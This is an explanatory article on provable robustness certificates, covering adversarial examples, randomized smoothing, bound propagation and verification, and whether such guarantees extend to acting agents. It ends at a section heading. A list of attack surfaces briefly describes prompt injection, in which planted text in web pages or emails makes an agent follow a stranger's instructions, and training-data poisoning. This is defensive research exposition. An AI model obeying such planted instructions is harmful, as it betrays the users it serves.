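# Can provable robustness guarantees be extended from classifiers to agents that take actions?

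## What is a robustness certificate, and what changes when a model acts?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's output keeps a stated property under every input change in a defined set. Some certificates are statistical and hold with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Researchers developed these methods mainly for image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. An agent is a model that acts repeatedly, such as a program playing a video game, a controller steering a car, or a language model that reads web pages and operates software. Its actions change the inputs it receives next, so a proof about a single output does not automatically cover a sequence of them.

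### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

Certificates address adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) gives a typical case. SqueezeNet, an 18-layer network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, correctly labels a photograph of a golden retriever. An attack algorithm with access to the network's inner workings computes a small change to the pixels. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but SqueezeNet labels it a cabbage butterfly.

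Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed much of this to the way small changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who shifts every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by εmn. The total grows with n even though no single shift exceeds ε, and a photograph has many values. When they fooled GoogLeNet, another image network, each shift was the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

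To prove anything about "slight" changes one needs a measure of size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual ones, all of them norms, meaning ways of assigning a length to a change:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ. An attacker with an L0 budget of ten may repaint ten pixels in any colour and must leave the others alone.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any one value. The attacker may touch every pixel, but none of them by more than the budget.
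- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 1 buys one grey pixel turned from black to white, or else a change of about 0.0026 in each of the 150,528 values of a colour picture 224 pixels square.

A perturbation set is the exact collection of changes that an attacker or a fault may make. The most common one is the norm ball, which contains all the inputs within distance ε of an original input. A threat model consists of the perturbation set and what the attacker knows, controls and can react to. Most work on certificates assumes that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights.

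Norms match human judgement only roughly. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) alters a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. A nearly invisible change has an L2 size of 24.3, while a change that replaces the ball with a strawberry has a size of 23.2. Any L2 ball large enough to include the harmless change therefore also includes the one that should change the label.

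### Why researchers turned to proofs

A defence can be tested by attacking it, but defences that pass such tests have often failed against later attacks. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built new attacks that succeeded on every image. Two years later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on obscuring the gradient, the signal that attack algorithms follow. The new attacks circumvented six of those completely and one partially. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen of the further defences they examined, even though nearly all of the original papers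 had reported attacks meant to target the defence.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the total number of broken defences above fifty. It predicts fewer breaks for large language models because attacking them takes so many resources that many outsiders will not try. If that is right, a defence's survival is weaker evidence of robustness now than it was for small image networks.

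Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can. Failed attacks can't establish the defender's claim, however many there are, because it covers *all* perturbations, including those nobody has thought of yet. A proof can establish it for the set of perturbations the proof covers. Still, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, judge that even robustness to small norm-bounded changes remains largely unsolved, and they call it a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness.

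### What a certificate states

Let F(x) be the label a classifier gives to input x. A certificate at x with radius ε guarantees that F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. The largest ε for which this guarantee holds is the certified radius at x. Each input needs its own certificate. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, avoid the common phrase "certified defense" because a network trained with such methods has no certificate for data it has not yet seen.

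*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, recasts the question as a minimisation. The network scores every class, and the task is to find the smallest lead the correct class has over a given rival anywhere in the ball. If that smallest lead is above zero for every rival, the label cannot change within the ball. An attack searches for an input with a low lead, which gives an upper bound on the minimum, while a proof gives a lower bound. If the best known attack succeeds at a radius of 0.03 and the best proof reaches 0.01, the largest radius at which the label cannot change is somewhere between the two.

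A sound method never certifies something false, though it may fail to certify something true. A sound method is also complete if it refuses to certify an input only when an adversarial example exists. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so the running time of every known complete method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Methods for larger networks therefore usually compute a lower bound that is quick to find but may be too low. When an incomplete method refuses to certify an input, we can't tell from the refusal alone whether the network is fragile there or the bound is too low.

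Soundness can be absolute or statistical. A deterministic method never certifies a vulnerable input, while a statistical method may do so with a small probability fixed in advance, say 0.1%. This risk comes from the method's random sampling and applies to the certificate as a whole, which still covers every perturbation in the set. A confidence of 99.9% therefore does not mean that 99.9% of perturbations are harmless. Randomized smoothing, which derives a radius from a model's answers on many noisy copies of an input, gives statistical certificates.

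### An agent as a Markov decision process

The video game Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, illustrates most of the terms used to describe an agent. At each step t, the game is in some state s, which consists of the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles. The agent receives an observation, here the image on the screen, and its policy π turns the observation into an action a, such as moving the paddle up. In the transition that follows, the game moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward of +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, and 0 otherwise. The horizon T is the number of steps in an episode. The return is the total reward over the episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less.

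A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward rule, transition probabilities and a discount, written (S, A, R, p, γ). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The process is partially observable when observations reveal only part of the state. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers this the more realistic model for most tasks. A language agent can be described in the same way. Its state might include a mailbox and a set of files, its observations are text, and its actions are commands to software. The reward is harder to specify, since few people can write a formula for whether an agent dealt with their email properly.

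Small perturbations can make an agent fail as badly as a classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a standard deep Q-network, which estimates the return that would follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Its Pong score fell from +21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum, when an attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range.

A second agent, trained by a different algorithm and also without any defence, still scored +21 under the same attack. Oikarinen and colleagues then computed which actions a perturbation of that size might induce at each step, and had the agent always take the one it rated lowest. It scored −21. That figure may be too low, because the computation can admit actions that no real perturbation would produce. Still, the failed attack alone could not rule out any score between −21 and +21.

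### Where an attacker can interfere

An attacker can target a classifier through its input or its training data. An agent has more points of entry, and a certificate for one does not cover the others.

- Observations. The attacker alters what the agent sees while the world stays as it was. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, picture a car whose satellite positioning is slightly off: the policy plans a sensible route from the wrong place and hits a wall. They write B(s) for the set of states that the attacker may present in place of s.
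- Actions. The policy picks one action and the attacker substitutes another. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that does more damage by distributing its changes over several time steps.
- Environment dynamics. The agent sees the truth, but the world responds differently, because a mass or a length has changed. Much work under the name "robust reinforcement learning" concerns this case, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing it with perturbed observations. An attacker can also rearrange the scene before the agent starts. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) points out that the same changes can arise by accident, when the place of use differs from the place of training.
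- Another agent. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player trained purely to exploit a strong opponent can beat it easily. In Pong, such a player's odd paddle movements would reach the victim as perfectly genuine images, so a certificate against altered pixels would be no help.
- Text that the agent reads. A stranger can plant instructions in a web page or an email, which the agent then follows (prompt injection). Here the norm ball gives out. Rando and colleagues observe that research on language models almost always leaves the attacker's input unbounded, since any text at all might trigger a violation.
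- Training data and rewards. Poisoning, the corruption of what a model learns from, happens before the agent is in use. A certificate about later inputs takes the trained network as given, and a poisoned network can hold a valid one.

### What acting changes

A classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next, but an agent's mistake changes the state it reaches and may lead to observations unlike any in its training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses this problem for policies trained to copy an expert. The errors there come from imperfect learning rather than an attacker, but they spread in the same way. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of a T-step episode, and never recovers from it. A mistake at the first step then loses T steps, and one at the second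 loses T − 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) adds these up to Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + …, which grows roughly as T²ε until it nears its maximum of T. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy loses about 4.9 steps per episode on average, while a classifier with the same error rate would get an average of 0.1 out of 100 separate pictures wrong.

The same paper proves that no learning algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions. Ross and colleagues show that the cost grows only in proportion to T if the policy's error rate is low in the situations that its own actions produce and the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps.

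Someone can record an episode and certify the agent's action at every observation in it. If every certificate holds and the environment involves no chance, the attacked episode is identical to the recorded one. But once an attack can change even one action, the rest of the recording may no longer match what the agent sees. Two possible actions at each of 100 steps give about 10³⁰ possible episodes, too many to check one at a time.

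Time also helps the attacker. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) considers an adaptive attacker, one who chooses each perturbation after seeing what has happened so far. (In papers on classifiers, an "adaptive attack" is one designed against a particular defence.) The attacker has a single L2 budget, B, for the whole episode. They could spread it evenly over 100 steps, with a perturbation of B/10 at each, or wait until the ball is close to the paddle and use all of B on that frame. In their formal analysis, Zhang and colleagues assume a simpler attacker, who follows a fixed rule from the current state to a perturbation, and they leave attackers with memory to later work.

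Finally, unlike a photograph to be classified, an agent's situation often has no single right answer. Oikarinen and colleagues note that switching between two actions under attack does no harm if they lead to nearly equal returns. At a perturbation of 1/255, they could prove that one of their Pong agents would keep the same action at only 89% of steps, yet it kept its score of +21 even when it took the worst action they could not rule out. A criterion that required the action to stay the same would have counted about a tenth of its play as failure.

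It is also not always possible to establish which action is best. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) studies language agents by running each candidate action many times and comparing average scores. It uses "certify" in a purely statistical sense, with no attacker involved. A gap of 0.40 between the best action and the next could almost always be certified after 128 runs of each. A gap of 0.06 was still unresolved after 512 runs of each, and no amount of sampling can resolve an exact tie.

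An attacker can change which policy is best. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which the policy that is best without an attacker gets no reward once an attacker misreports the states, while choosing actions at random still gets some. They also prove that in some problems with such an attacker, no policy that uses only the current observation is best from every starting state.

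## How does randomized smoothing certify a classifier?

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by vote. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and has the network label them all. The most common label is the answer. A small change to the original image barely alters the noisy copies as a group, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. If the winning label's lead is large enough, the answer can't change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how large a change the vote is guaranteed to withstand in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

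The method only counts labels and uses no information about the network's internals. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property. Smoothing therefore applies to any classifier, whatever its size or design.

### From votes to a radius

Call the original network the base classifier, f. The noise is Gaussian: every pixel value gets its own random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every input within L2 distance R of x, where

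R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability back to z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB.

Most papers use a simpler form of the formula. The runner-up can have at most the remaining votes, so pB is at most 1 − pA, and substituting that bound gives R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA at least 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. The simpler form can give a smaller radius than the full formula because it treats all the remaining votes as if they went to one label. If the winner has 80% of the votes and no other label has more than 5%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.62 at the same σ, while the simpler one gives 0.42.

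These changes are small, since turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white is an L2 change of 1. The noise is much larger, with a total L2 size of about 194 for σ = 0.5 in a 224 × 224 colour image. But nearly all of it is perpendicular to the attacker's change, and its typical size along any single direction is only σ. This is why the radius is a small multiple of σ.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

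The proof assumes nothing about f except its share of votes at x, so it must hold for the worst-case f consistent with those votes. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and the attacker moves the picture a distance d. The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and this cloud moves with it without changing shape. We know that f gives label A to at least a fraction pA of the original cloud, and we need to find the smallest fraction of the moved cloud that it could label A.

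The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests, settles this. A statistician who must decide which of two distributions produced an observation does best by ranking the possible observations according to how much likelier they are under one distribution than under the other, and drawing a line somewhere in that ranking. Someone designing the worst possible f has the same problem. They must label as A a region that holds pA of the first cloud, and they want it to hold as little as possible of the second. So they fill it with the points where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first. If u is how far a point lies from x in the direction of the attacker's change, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

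exp((ud − d²/2)/σ²).

This depends only on u and grows with it. The worst region is therefore a half-space, which is everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change.

The remaining calculation is one-dimensional. For the region to contain a share pA of the first cloud, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x. Moving the cloud a distance d towards the boundary leaves label A with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, label A keeps at least 91% of the votes after a change of size 0.5 and at least 63% after a change of size 1.0. The guaranteed share falls to half at a change of size 1.16.

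The bound is tight because the half-space is a possible classifier. For any change longer than R, some f matches the known probabilities but has a smoothed version that switches label, so no proof can get a larger radius from the vote shares alone. A real network is rarely a half-space, and its smoothed version may well be robust beyond R, but proving this would require more information about the network. The certified set is an L2 ball. Other perturbation sets are harder to certify. L∞ guarantees weaken as the input dimension grows, and text needs a different kind of randomness.

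The argument also applies to functions that output values between 0 and 1 instead of labels. It limits how far such a function's average under noise can move when the input changes, which makes it possible to smooth an agent's policy.

Earlier guarantees were looser. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) derived one from differential privacy, a technique for protecting people whose records are in a database. A differentially private computation includes enough randomness that changing one record hardly affects the distribution of its results. The probability of any outcome can rise to at most eᵃ times its original value plus a small constant b. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the picture as the database and its pixels as the records. The same limit then applies to each label's average score, and the winning label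 is safe if its average exceeds e²ᵃ times the runner-up's plus (1 + eᵃ)b. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.01, if the runner-up averages 0.20, the winner must average more than 0.57 for this guarantee to hold.

The PixelDP system was the first certified defence to run on a large network for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It certified 16% of test pictures at radius 0.5, while Cohen and colleagues certified 49%, partly because their formula gives a larger radius for the same votes.

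### Estimating the votes

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it by sampling (a Monte Carlo method). Cohen and colleagues do it in four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
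4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the most common label in a small sample tends to be overrepresented in that sample.

Estimating pA from samples usually reduces the radius only slightly. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower bound is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius shrinks from 1.163 to about 1.145. The sample size matters much more when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. That is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify, even if f returns the same label for every input and the true radius is infinite. The limit is 3.20σ with 10,000 samples and only 4.35σ with a million.

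Better statistical methods can recover some of the loss. Using the full formula with pB requires bounds on many labels at once, and the usual correction divides the permitted 0.1% chance of error among all the classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) introduces a confidence interval that typically behaves as if there were only three to five classes. This enlarges the certified radii on ImageNet without extra runs of the network.

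### What the certificate covers, and what it costs

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f, so a developer who certifies a network by smoothing and then deploys it without smoothing has no guarantee. The deployed system has to classify many noisy copies of each input and take a vote.

Labeling a picture takes fewer votes than certifying it. On 2019 hardware, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, but only 0.15 seconds to label one using 100 noisy copies, with 65% accuracy. With fewer copies, however, the vote is more often too close for the system to pick a label. It abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

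An attacker who can't cause a wrong label, except with the small failure probability, can still make the classifier abstain. Just inside the certified radius, the winning class may hold barely more than half the votes, in which case a sampled vote will often end in abstention. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear margin. Without a safeguard like this, a certified system that must act at every moment would need a safe way to act when the classifier abstains.

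Randomized smoothing also lowers accuracy. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote share, but it also removes detail from the picture, which lowers the vote share. The usual measure is certified accuracy at radius r, the percentage of test pictures that the procedure labels correctly and certifies to at least r. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of unaltered pictures and reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, but could not certify any picture beyond about 0.95. With σ = 1.0, it could certify 12% of pictures at radius 3, but was right on only 44% of unaltered pictures.

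Those networks had been trained on noisy pictures. The theorem covers any f, but it is of little use by itself for an off-the-shelf network. A network that wasn't trained on noise usually can't label noisy pictures, so the vote goes wrong even without an attack. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, smoothed an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5. The procedure returned the right label for 56.5% of unaltered pictures when the classifier had been trained with noise, and for 0.4% when it hadn't.

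### Better base classifiers

Since the formula is tight, most of the later progress has come from base classifiers that more consistently predict the same label under noise. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% by training on attacks against the smoothed classifier.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a second network in front of an unmodified classifier to remove the noise. The proof still applies without changes because the denoiser and the classifier together form a single classifier. This first version reached only 33% certified accuracy.

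Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. The model expects a picture scaled by √α with noise of variance 1 − α, where α depends on the noise level. They therefore chose the noise level at which (1 − α)/α equals σ², rescaled the noisy picture to match, denoised it and classified the result. Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small passes, but a single pass gave better accuracy here. They argue that the first pass already has all the available information about the picture, and each later pass adds a little new noise.

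Smoothing an existing classifier, without retraining it, gave correct answers with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 71.1% of pictures. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures is 88.6% without smoothing and 82.8% with it. On about 12% of pictures, the smoothed classifier was right but its certified radius was below 0.5.

At radius 3 the same system reached only 13.1%, less than the 20% that adversarial training had achieved. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace the weakness to the denoiser, which estimates the noise and subtracts it. Any error in its estimate stays in the picture, multiplied by σ, so under heavy noise the denoised pictures no longer resemble those the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on noise chosen so that the leftover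 error would confuse it as much as possible.

The resulting ImageNet accuracies are the highest found among smoothing papers from 2025 and 2026, but they come from only 100 test pictures. At radius 0.5, sampling error alone means the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 82%, so the 74% does not establish a lead over Carlini and colleagues' 71.1%. The 29% at radius 3 is clearly better than their 13.1%. It is also hard to achieve, because with 10,000 noisy copies and σ = 1.0, a picture is certified at that radius only if at most three copies get a different label.

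| Work | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 2.0 | at 3.0 | Noisy copies | Pictures tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 100,000 | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – | 100,000 | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 10,000 | 100 |

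Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, aimed for speed as well as accuracy. They trained one network to both denoise and classify, by teaching it to represent more and less noisy versions of the same picture in the same way. One of their smaller models certified a picture in 6 seconds with 10,000 noisy copies and reached 62.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. When they ran Carlini and colleagues' method with a classifier of similar size, it took almost four minutes per picture and reached 61.0%. Another diffusion method took 52 minutes per picture and reached 64.6%.

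Lin and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a calculation. They treat the network as roughly linear around the input, derive an approximate distribution of votes, and draw their samples from that. This cuts the time per ImageNet picture from about 124 seconds to 11, and they report 58.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for a network trained without noise. They call the guarantee formal, but it applies to the approximation, which their own comparison suggests is poor. The approximation gives 67.0% accuracy on unaltered pictures, while sampling with real noise, on a network also trained without it, gives the 0.4% mentioned above. Their figures therefore shouldn't be ranked with the others.

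A classifier can be certified without sampling if its network is built so that the output provably cannot change faster than a known rate. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such a design to two billion parameters. Its certificates come from a single run and have no failure probability. It certifies 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1.0, compared with 54.3% for Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier. LipNeXt's accuracy on unaltered pictures in that setting is 41.0%.

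## How do bound propagation and formal verification certify a network?

Bound propagation certifies a network by calculating the range of each neuron's output, layer by layer, from the range of each input value. This gives limits on the final output that hold for the whole perturbation set. Formal verification adds a search to such calculations and, given enough time, can settle any precisely stated question about the output. Both methods need the network's weights and work without random sampling.

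Most networks alternate between linear layers and activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums them and adds constants. An activation function then changes each sum separately. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. If a ReLU's input has the same sign throughout the perturbation set, the neuron is stable, meaning it either always passes its input on unchanged or always outputs 0. If the sign depends on the perturbation, the neuron is unstable. Verification methods differ mainly in how they treat unstable neurons.

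A very small network shows the differences. It has one input, x, between −1 and 1, two neurons, and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The task is to prove that y stays below 1.5. The bound holds because y equals the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1, but both neurons are unstable.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes each layer's intervals by their midpoints μ and half-widths r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns the midpoints into Wμ + b and the half-widths into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to the two ends of each interval gives the ends of the new interval. The whole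 method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1]. ReLU turns each interval into [0, 1], and adding them gives [0, 2]. Since 2 is above 1.5, the method can't certify the network. The bound is too high because the first neuron outputs 1 only when x = 1, and the second only when x = −1. An interval doesn't show which input produces which value, so the method adds two maximums that never occur together. This can happen at every layer of a deep network.

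Certifying a classifier means bounding the correct class's lead over each rival. The obvious method compares the correct class's lowest possible score with the rival's highest. Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound by merging the subtraction into the last linear layer. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies between 0 and 1, the correct class scores h + 0.5, and the rival scores h. Bounding the scores separately allows 0.5 for the correct class and 1 for the rival, so the certificate fails. Subtracting first cancels h and shows that the lead is always 0.5.

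### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron's output from below and above with two linear functions instead of two numbers. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), chooses these functions separately for each neuron. It also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh.

Suppose an unstable ReLU has an input z that ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. The upper function is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends, u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower function is αz, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. Both l and u come from bounds on the earlier layers, so if those bounds are loose, these lines will be too.

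In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. This gives (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When we add these upper bounds, x cancels and the sum is 1, which proves that y stays below 1.5.

The choice of slope α affects how tight the lower bound is. Suppose we also want to prove that y never falls below −0.5. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the lower bound on y is x, which can be as low as −1, so the proof fails. With equal slopes, the lower bound is 0, which is enough to prove the claim. Every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, so a verifier can search for the best ones without risking a false certificate. α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that does this, searches with the same kind of gradient method used to train networks.

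Linear relaxation can still fail to certify a property that holds. Even in the example, the upper bound allows y = 1 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. This error would carry over into the bounds of any later layers.

### Exact methods

One exact, and therefore complete, method is mixed-integer programming, which maximises or minimises a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The encoding gives each unstable neuron a variable b that is either 0 or 1. If z is the neuron's input and a its output, the constraints are

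a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ub and a ≤ z − l(1 − b).

Setting b = 1 forces a to equal z, and setting b = 0 forces it to equal 0, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. The example has two such variables, so there are four combinations. With the first neuron on and the second off, x is at least 0 and y = x. With the first off and the second on, x is at most 0 and y = −x. The other two combinations are possible only at x = 0. The largest y is therefore 1. If b could take any value between 0 and 1, the highest possible a would be u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line from linear relaxation.

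Gowal and colleagues checked their networks with a commercial mixed-integer solver, limited to ten minutes per image. If neither the solver nor a linear relaxation could establish whether the network was robust on an image, they counted that image as vulnerable. In one of their examples, a gradient attack with 200 steps and 10 random starts could not make a small network misread a handwritten 8, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same maximum size, 0.1 per pixel, that made the network read it as a 2.

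Satisfiability solvers treat "this neuron is on" as a true-or-false statement and search for a combination of on/off settings that would violate the property. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, works this way. In the example, the solver looks for an x that makes y at least 1.5. If the first neuron is on, then x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0, and y = x, which is at most 1. This is a contradiction, so the first neuron must be off in any violation. But then x is at most 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1, so no violation exists and the property holds. In larger networks, a contradiction may involve only a few neurons. By recording it, the solver can skip every other combination that gives those neurons the same settings.

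The third exact method, branch and bound, divides the problem into parts and computes bounds for each, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. If a bound is too loose to show whether the property holds in a part, the verifier divides that part again. The property holds if it holds in every part, and a single counterexample refutes it.

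In the example, we can split on the sign of x. When x is in [0, 1], the second neuron's input is in [−1, 0], so its output is 0 and interval bounds keep y in [0, 1]. When x is in [−1, 0], the first neuron outputs 0 and y has the same bounds. Both upper bounds are below 1.5, so even interval bound propagation succeeds after one split.

Splitting the input works well for networks with few inputs. Image networks have thousands, so their verifiers usually split on the sign of an unstable neuron's input instead. Splitting on k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, so exact verification can take exponential time.

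### How α,β-CROWN combines these methods

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, which bounds each branch by linear relaxation on a graphics processor. For smaller networks, it can also use mixed-integer programming.

The β is a coefficient used to include the condition from a split in the bound. On the branch where x is at least 0, y is at least x, but if we ignore the split and let x range over [−1, 1], this lower bound can be as low as −1. We can subtract βx from the bound for any β of at least 0, and it stays sound because βx is never negative on this branch. With β = 1, the bound becomes x − x = 0, which is the true minimum. The verifier optimises β along with the slopes α.

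### Training a network to be easy to bound

Interval bounds are often too loose to certify anything about an ordinary network. Certified training makes them tighter by including them in the training objective. For each training picture, Gowal and colleagues compute the network's usual scores and a worst-case set, in which the correct class gets its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. Training then minimises

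κ × (loss on the usual scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores).

Training starts with κ at 1 and the perturbation radius at 0. Then κ gradually falls, typically to 1/2, while the radius rises to its target. This gradual change keeps training stable. The network adapts until even the simple interval bounds are fairly tight.

For handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, this reduced the share of test pictures without a certificate from 19.3%, the best earlier result, to 8.1%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the share fell from 78.2% to 68.0% with changes of up to 8/255. A network trained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels could be certified on only 6.1% of them, with changes of up to 1/255.

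The best training methods are still based on interval bounds, even though tighter bounds exist. Newer methods combine interval bounds with attacks. SABR applies the bounds to a smaller box inside the perturbation set, placed around a point found by an attack. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the worst-case loss and the loss on an attacked picture. The SABR loss does not cover the whole perturbation set, but the final certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the network after training.

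Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained with MTL-IBP:

| Pictures and L∞ radius | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and certified | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
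| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The wider network appears less robust than the standard one at 2/255, but this may only reflect the verifier's time limit. If all the undecided images were robust, the wider network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network.

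Developers can trade certified accuracy against ordinary accuracy by adjusting the training settings, which makes it hard to compare methods by a single result. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned each method across a range of trade-offs. They found that most methods could beat their published results, and that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger perturbation radii. SABR generally did best when ordinary accuracy mattered more, and MTL-IBP generally did best when certified accuracy mattered more.

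### What verifiers can solve in competition

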